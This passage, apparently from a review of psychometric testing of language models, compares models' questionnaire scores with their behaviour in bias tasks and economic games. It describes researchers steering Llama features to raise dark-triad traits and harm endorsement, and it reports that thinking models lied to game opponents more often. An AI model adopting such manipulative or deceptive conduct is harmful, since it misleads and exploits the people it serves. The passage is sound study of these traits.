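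Changing the vocabulary therefore didn't close the gap, but the answer format may still matter. When the questionnaire used a choice of actions in a scenario, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on an agreement scale (average correlation −0.07), even though both formats targeted the same tendencies.

Whether a questionnaire appears to predict behaviour can also depend on who rates the behaviour. When three language models rated the same answers as people, their ratings of responsiveness correlated with self-report at 0.53, compared with 0.18 for people's ratings. Researchers who used only language models as judges could have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked.

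*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* found that models with lower scores on sexism and racism tests tended to show more bias in practical tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism, but its reference letters for women contained many words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can hurt applicants. Larger models within a family tended to score lower on racism while recommending better-off neighbourhoods to white users more than to Black users. The researchers suggest that a blunt test statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that an ordinary request for a letter does not.

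The tests did correlate with each other as they do in people, at 0.47 for sexism and racism. Human-like correlations between questionnaires are therefore poor evidence that the questionnaires predict behaviour. The size of the mismatch between scores and behaviour is uncertain, because the letter task measured sexism narrowly, by counting stereotyped words, and only 16 models completed the practical tasks.

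### Is the gap smaller in reasoning-trained models?

Only Song and colleagues give separate figures for reasoning-trained models. For the BFI-44, the rank correlation between self-report and everyday answers averages 0.40 for the two gpt-oss models and 0.22 for the other six. For the longer of the two values questionnaires, it averages 0.27 for gpt-oss and 0.33 for the others. Neither difference is evidence about reasoning training, because the gpt-oss group is only two models from one developer. The gpt-oss models also seem to have reasoned before answering the questionnaires but not before the everyday answers, whose probabilities the researchers calculated directly after the question. This difference in method could by itself cause a mismatch between self-report and everyday answers.

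*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* includes four reasoning-trained models (R1, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) and the later chat model DeepSeek-V3.2, but its main results pool all 25 models. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate how much each model's self-report differs from its human ratings and compare the reasoning-trained models with the chat models. This would be a release comparison, and four reasoning-trained models would still be too few to settle the question.

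### Cooperation in economic games

Reasoning models behave differently from chat models in at least one area, economic games. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play six of these games, three about cooperation and three about punishing people who don't cooperate.

In the public goods game, four players each decide whether to keep their points or put them in a pool, which is doubled and then divided equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets 50 of them back, and so loses 50 points whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200 instead of 100. The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict between individual and group gain, but with two players. In the dictator game, the model decides how much to give to someone else.

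The table gives the rates over 100 trials per model and game, with the chat or non-thinking result first.

| Models | Share given, dictator game | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

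Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every row, but the size of the difference varied widely. V3 and R1 are the best-matched pair of releases, but V3 already did not cooperate in most trials, so R1 had little room to score lower. They differ most clearly in the dictator game. The Claude row compares two modes of the same model, and its small drops in cooperation suggest that writing out the reasoning has only a limited effect in that model.

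In GPT-4o, however, reasoning changed the result greatly without any further training. When Li and Shirado made it work through 15 steps before choosing, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%, which is 63 points of the 76-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. The content of the steps may have pushed it in that direction, since GPT-4o wrote them itself and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Still, the experiment makes it hard to attribute o1's low cooperation to reinforcement learning for reasoning. The Claude and GPT-4o results concern reasoning at the time of the answer, and the other pairs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of that training.

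It is also unclear whether the reasoning models are generally selfish. Keeping the points earns the most in a single round, and a model that treats the game as a mathematics problem will find that choice. o1 cooperated more when it played repeated rounds with GPT-4o. It punished less than GPT-4o when it saw one player treat another unfairly (59% against 98%), but R1 punished slightly more than V3 in the same game (100% against 95%). Low cooperation did reduce earnings over ten rounds, with groups of four o1 players earning an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o players.

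Three of these pairs (DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude) also appear in *Value Portrait*, where the reasoning version rated Benevolence higher each time. The two results are compatible because Benevolence concerns familiar people, while the other players in these games are strangers. Cooperating also means giving up points, which agreeing with kind advice does not require.

In all three pairs, the Benevolence ratings predicted the difference in cooperation in the wrong direction. A fairer test would use games that fit the definition of Benevolence, such as sharing money with a close friend who needs it. The same models would have to complete the ratings and play the games with the same amount of thinking.

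### Amplifying dark traits inside a model

The evidence for the SD3 is stronger when researchers deliberately change one model. Berg and Lulla (2026) did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model, in *Exploitation Without Deception*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, each labelled with what seems to activate it. They then steered the model, which means adding to a feature's activation while the model answers, without changing the weights.

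To choose features, the researchers had the model respond to 140 statements from older dark triad questionnaires, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one, and picked three features that best separated the two sets of responses. These had labels such as "Manipulation and control". For comparison, they also searched the labels for words such as "Machiavellian" and picked the top three results.

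The steered model then took several tests, including the SD3, an empathy questionnaire with a callousness scale, 12 workplace and everyday situations, and moral dilemmas. The harm column below covers dilemmas where neither moral rules nor good consequences could justify the harm. The other scores run from 1 to 5.

| Condition | SD3 | Callousness | Situations | Harm endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
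| No steering | 2.56 | 1.77 | 1.38 | 20% |
| Features from responses, weak | 2.72 | 2.53 | 1.60 | 18% |
| Features from responses, strong | 3.31 | 3.73 | 2.15 | 48% |
| Features from label search, strong | 2.96 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 46% |
| Prompt to be Machiavellian, no steering | 4.66 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 40% |

When the model was steered with the features from responses, stronger steering raised its SD3 scores and led it to make darker choices in the situations more often. A general tendency to agree does not explain the SD3 result well, because it affects the Machiavellianism scale most, but psychopathy rose by 1.35 and Machiavellianism by only 0.56. The model's ability to recognise emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. People with high dark triad scores similarly understand others' feelings but don't care about them.

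The features from the label search raised the model's SD3 scores without changing its choices in the situations. Berg and Lulla conclude that such features change only how a model describes itself, but this is too strong, because harm endorsement more than doubled under the same steering. The dilemmas may be the weaker measure, however, because harm endorsement also rose to 40% when the researchers steered against the dark features.

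They also report that steering did not change deception. In a game where the model could mislead another player about payoffs, its responses were the same in every condition, even when the prompt told it to be Machiavellian, so the game may not detect a willingness to lie. The two deception items among the 12 situations are better evidence. Both must have risen well above 1 under the Machiavellian prompt to produce the average of 4.83, but steering left both at 1.

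Each condition had only five runs, and the situations resemble a questionnaire because the model reads a description and answers with a number from 1 to 5. When the behaviour is less like answering a questionnaire, the link between scores and behaviour often disappears. In *The Personality Illusion*, a prompt to be agreeable strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on whether the model gave in to a user's opinion. Song and colleagues asked models to answer as people of different ages, sexes, education levels and political views. The resulting shifts in a values questionnaire resembled real differences between those groups, with an average similarity of 0.60, but the similarity for the everyday answers was −0.03.

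The steering result is compatible with the weak correlations across models. Steering changes one model greatly but may leave its habits of using the rating scale much the same. Different models can have similar dispositions and very different response biases. SD3 scores could therefore reflect a strong push towards callousness in Llama and still rank V3 and R1 in the wrong order. Lulla and colleagues' fine-tuning, which moved scores and choices together, also changed each model greatly.

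### Could reasoning improve self-report?

Reasoning might help a model describe itself accurately, because it lets the model consider how it usually behaves before giving a rating. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, found that reasoning helps with one kind of self-knowledge.

He tested 28 models on a text game in which players enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. At the end of a turn, the model learns that it must name the contents of one container. It earns a point for a correct answer and loses half a point if it asks a teammate first. If the model was in the room for the last change, it should answer without help. If it had left while others stayed, the contents may have changed, so it should ask. To choose correctly, the model has to notice when it may not know the answer.

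Without thinking, no model did notably better than the 50% expected by chance. With thinking, several recent models did as well as the ten human players. The thinking condition also included chat models that wrote out their steps, and some models took the test both ways, so the benefit comes at least partly from writing before acting. The experiment doesn't isolate any effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

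In a control, the prompt listed what each player knew. Success without thinking rose from 53% to 92% in the models that took this version. These models could choose the right action once they had the facts, so thinking probably helps by letting a model write out those facts for itself.

That doesn't carry over to trait scores. The game's prompt contains everything the model needs, including who left and who stayed, so the model can find the right answer by reading carefully. A prompt that asks whether the model "tends to be quiet" contains no record of its other conversations, and more reasoning can't recover one. Training might have left some information about the model's habits in its weights. If it didn't, longer reasoning may only produce a more plausible self-description.

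In the same game, thinking models also lied to opponents more often and were better at choosing when a lie would help, though the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini versions lied less than earlier ones.

Researchers could test whether reasoning improves models' self-reports by giving them a questionnaire, such as the one in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, with thinking on and off, then comparing both sets of answers with people's ratings of the same models. If it does, the answers given after thinking should correlate more strongly with those ratings.
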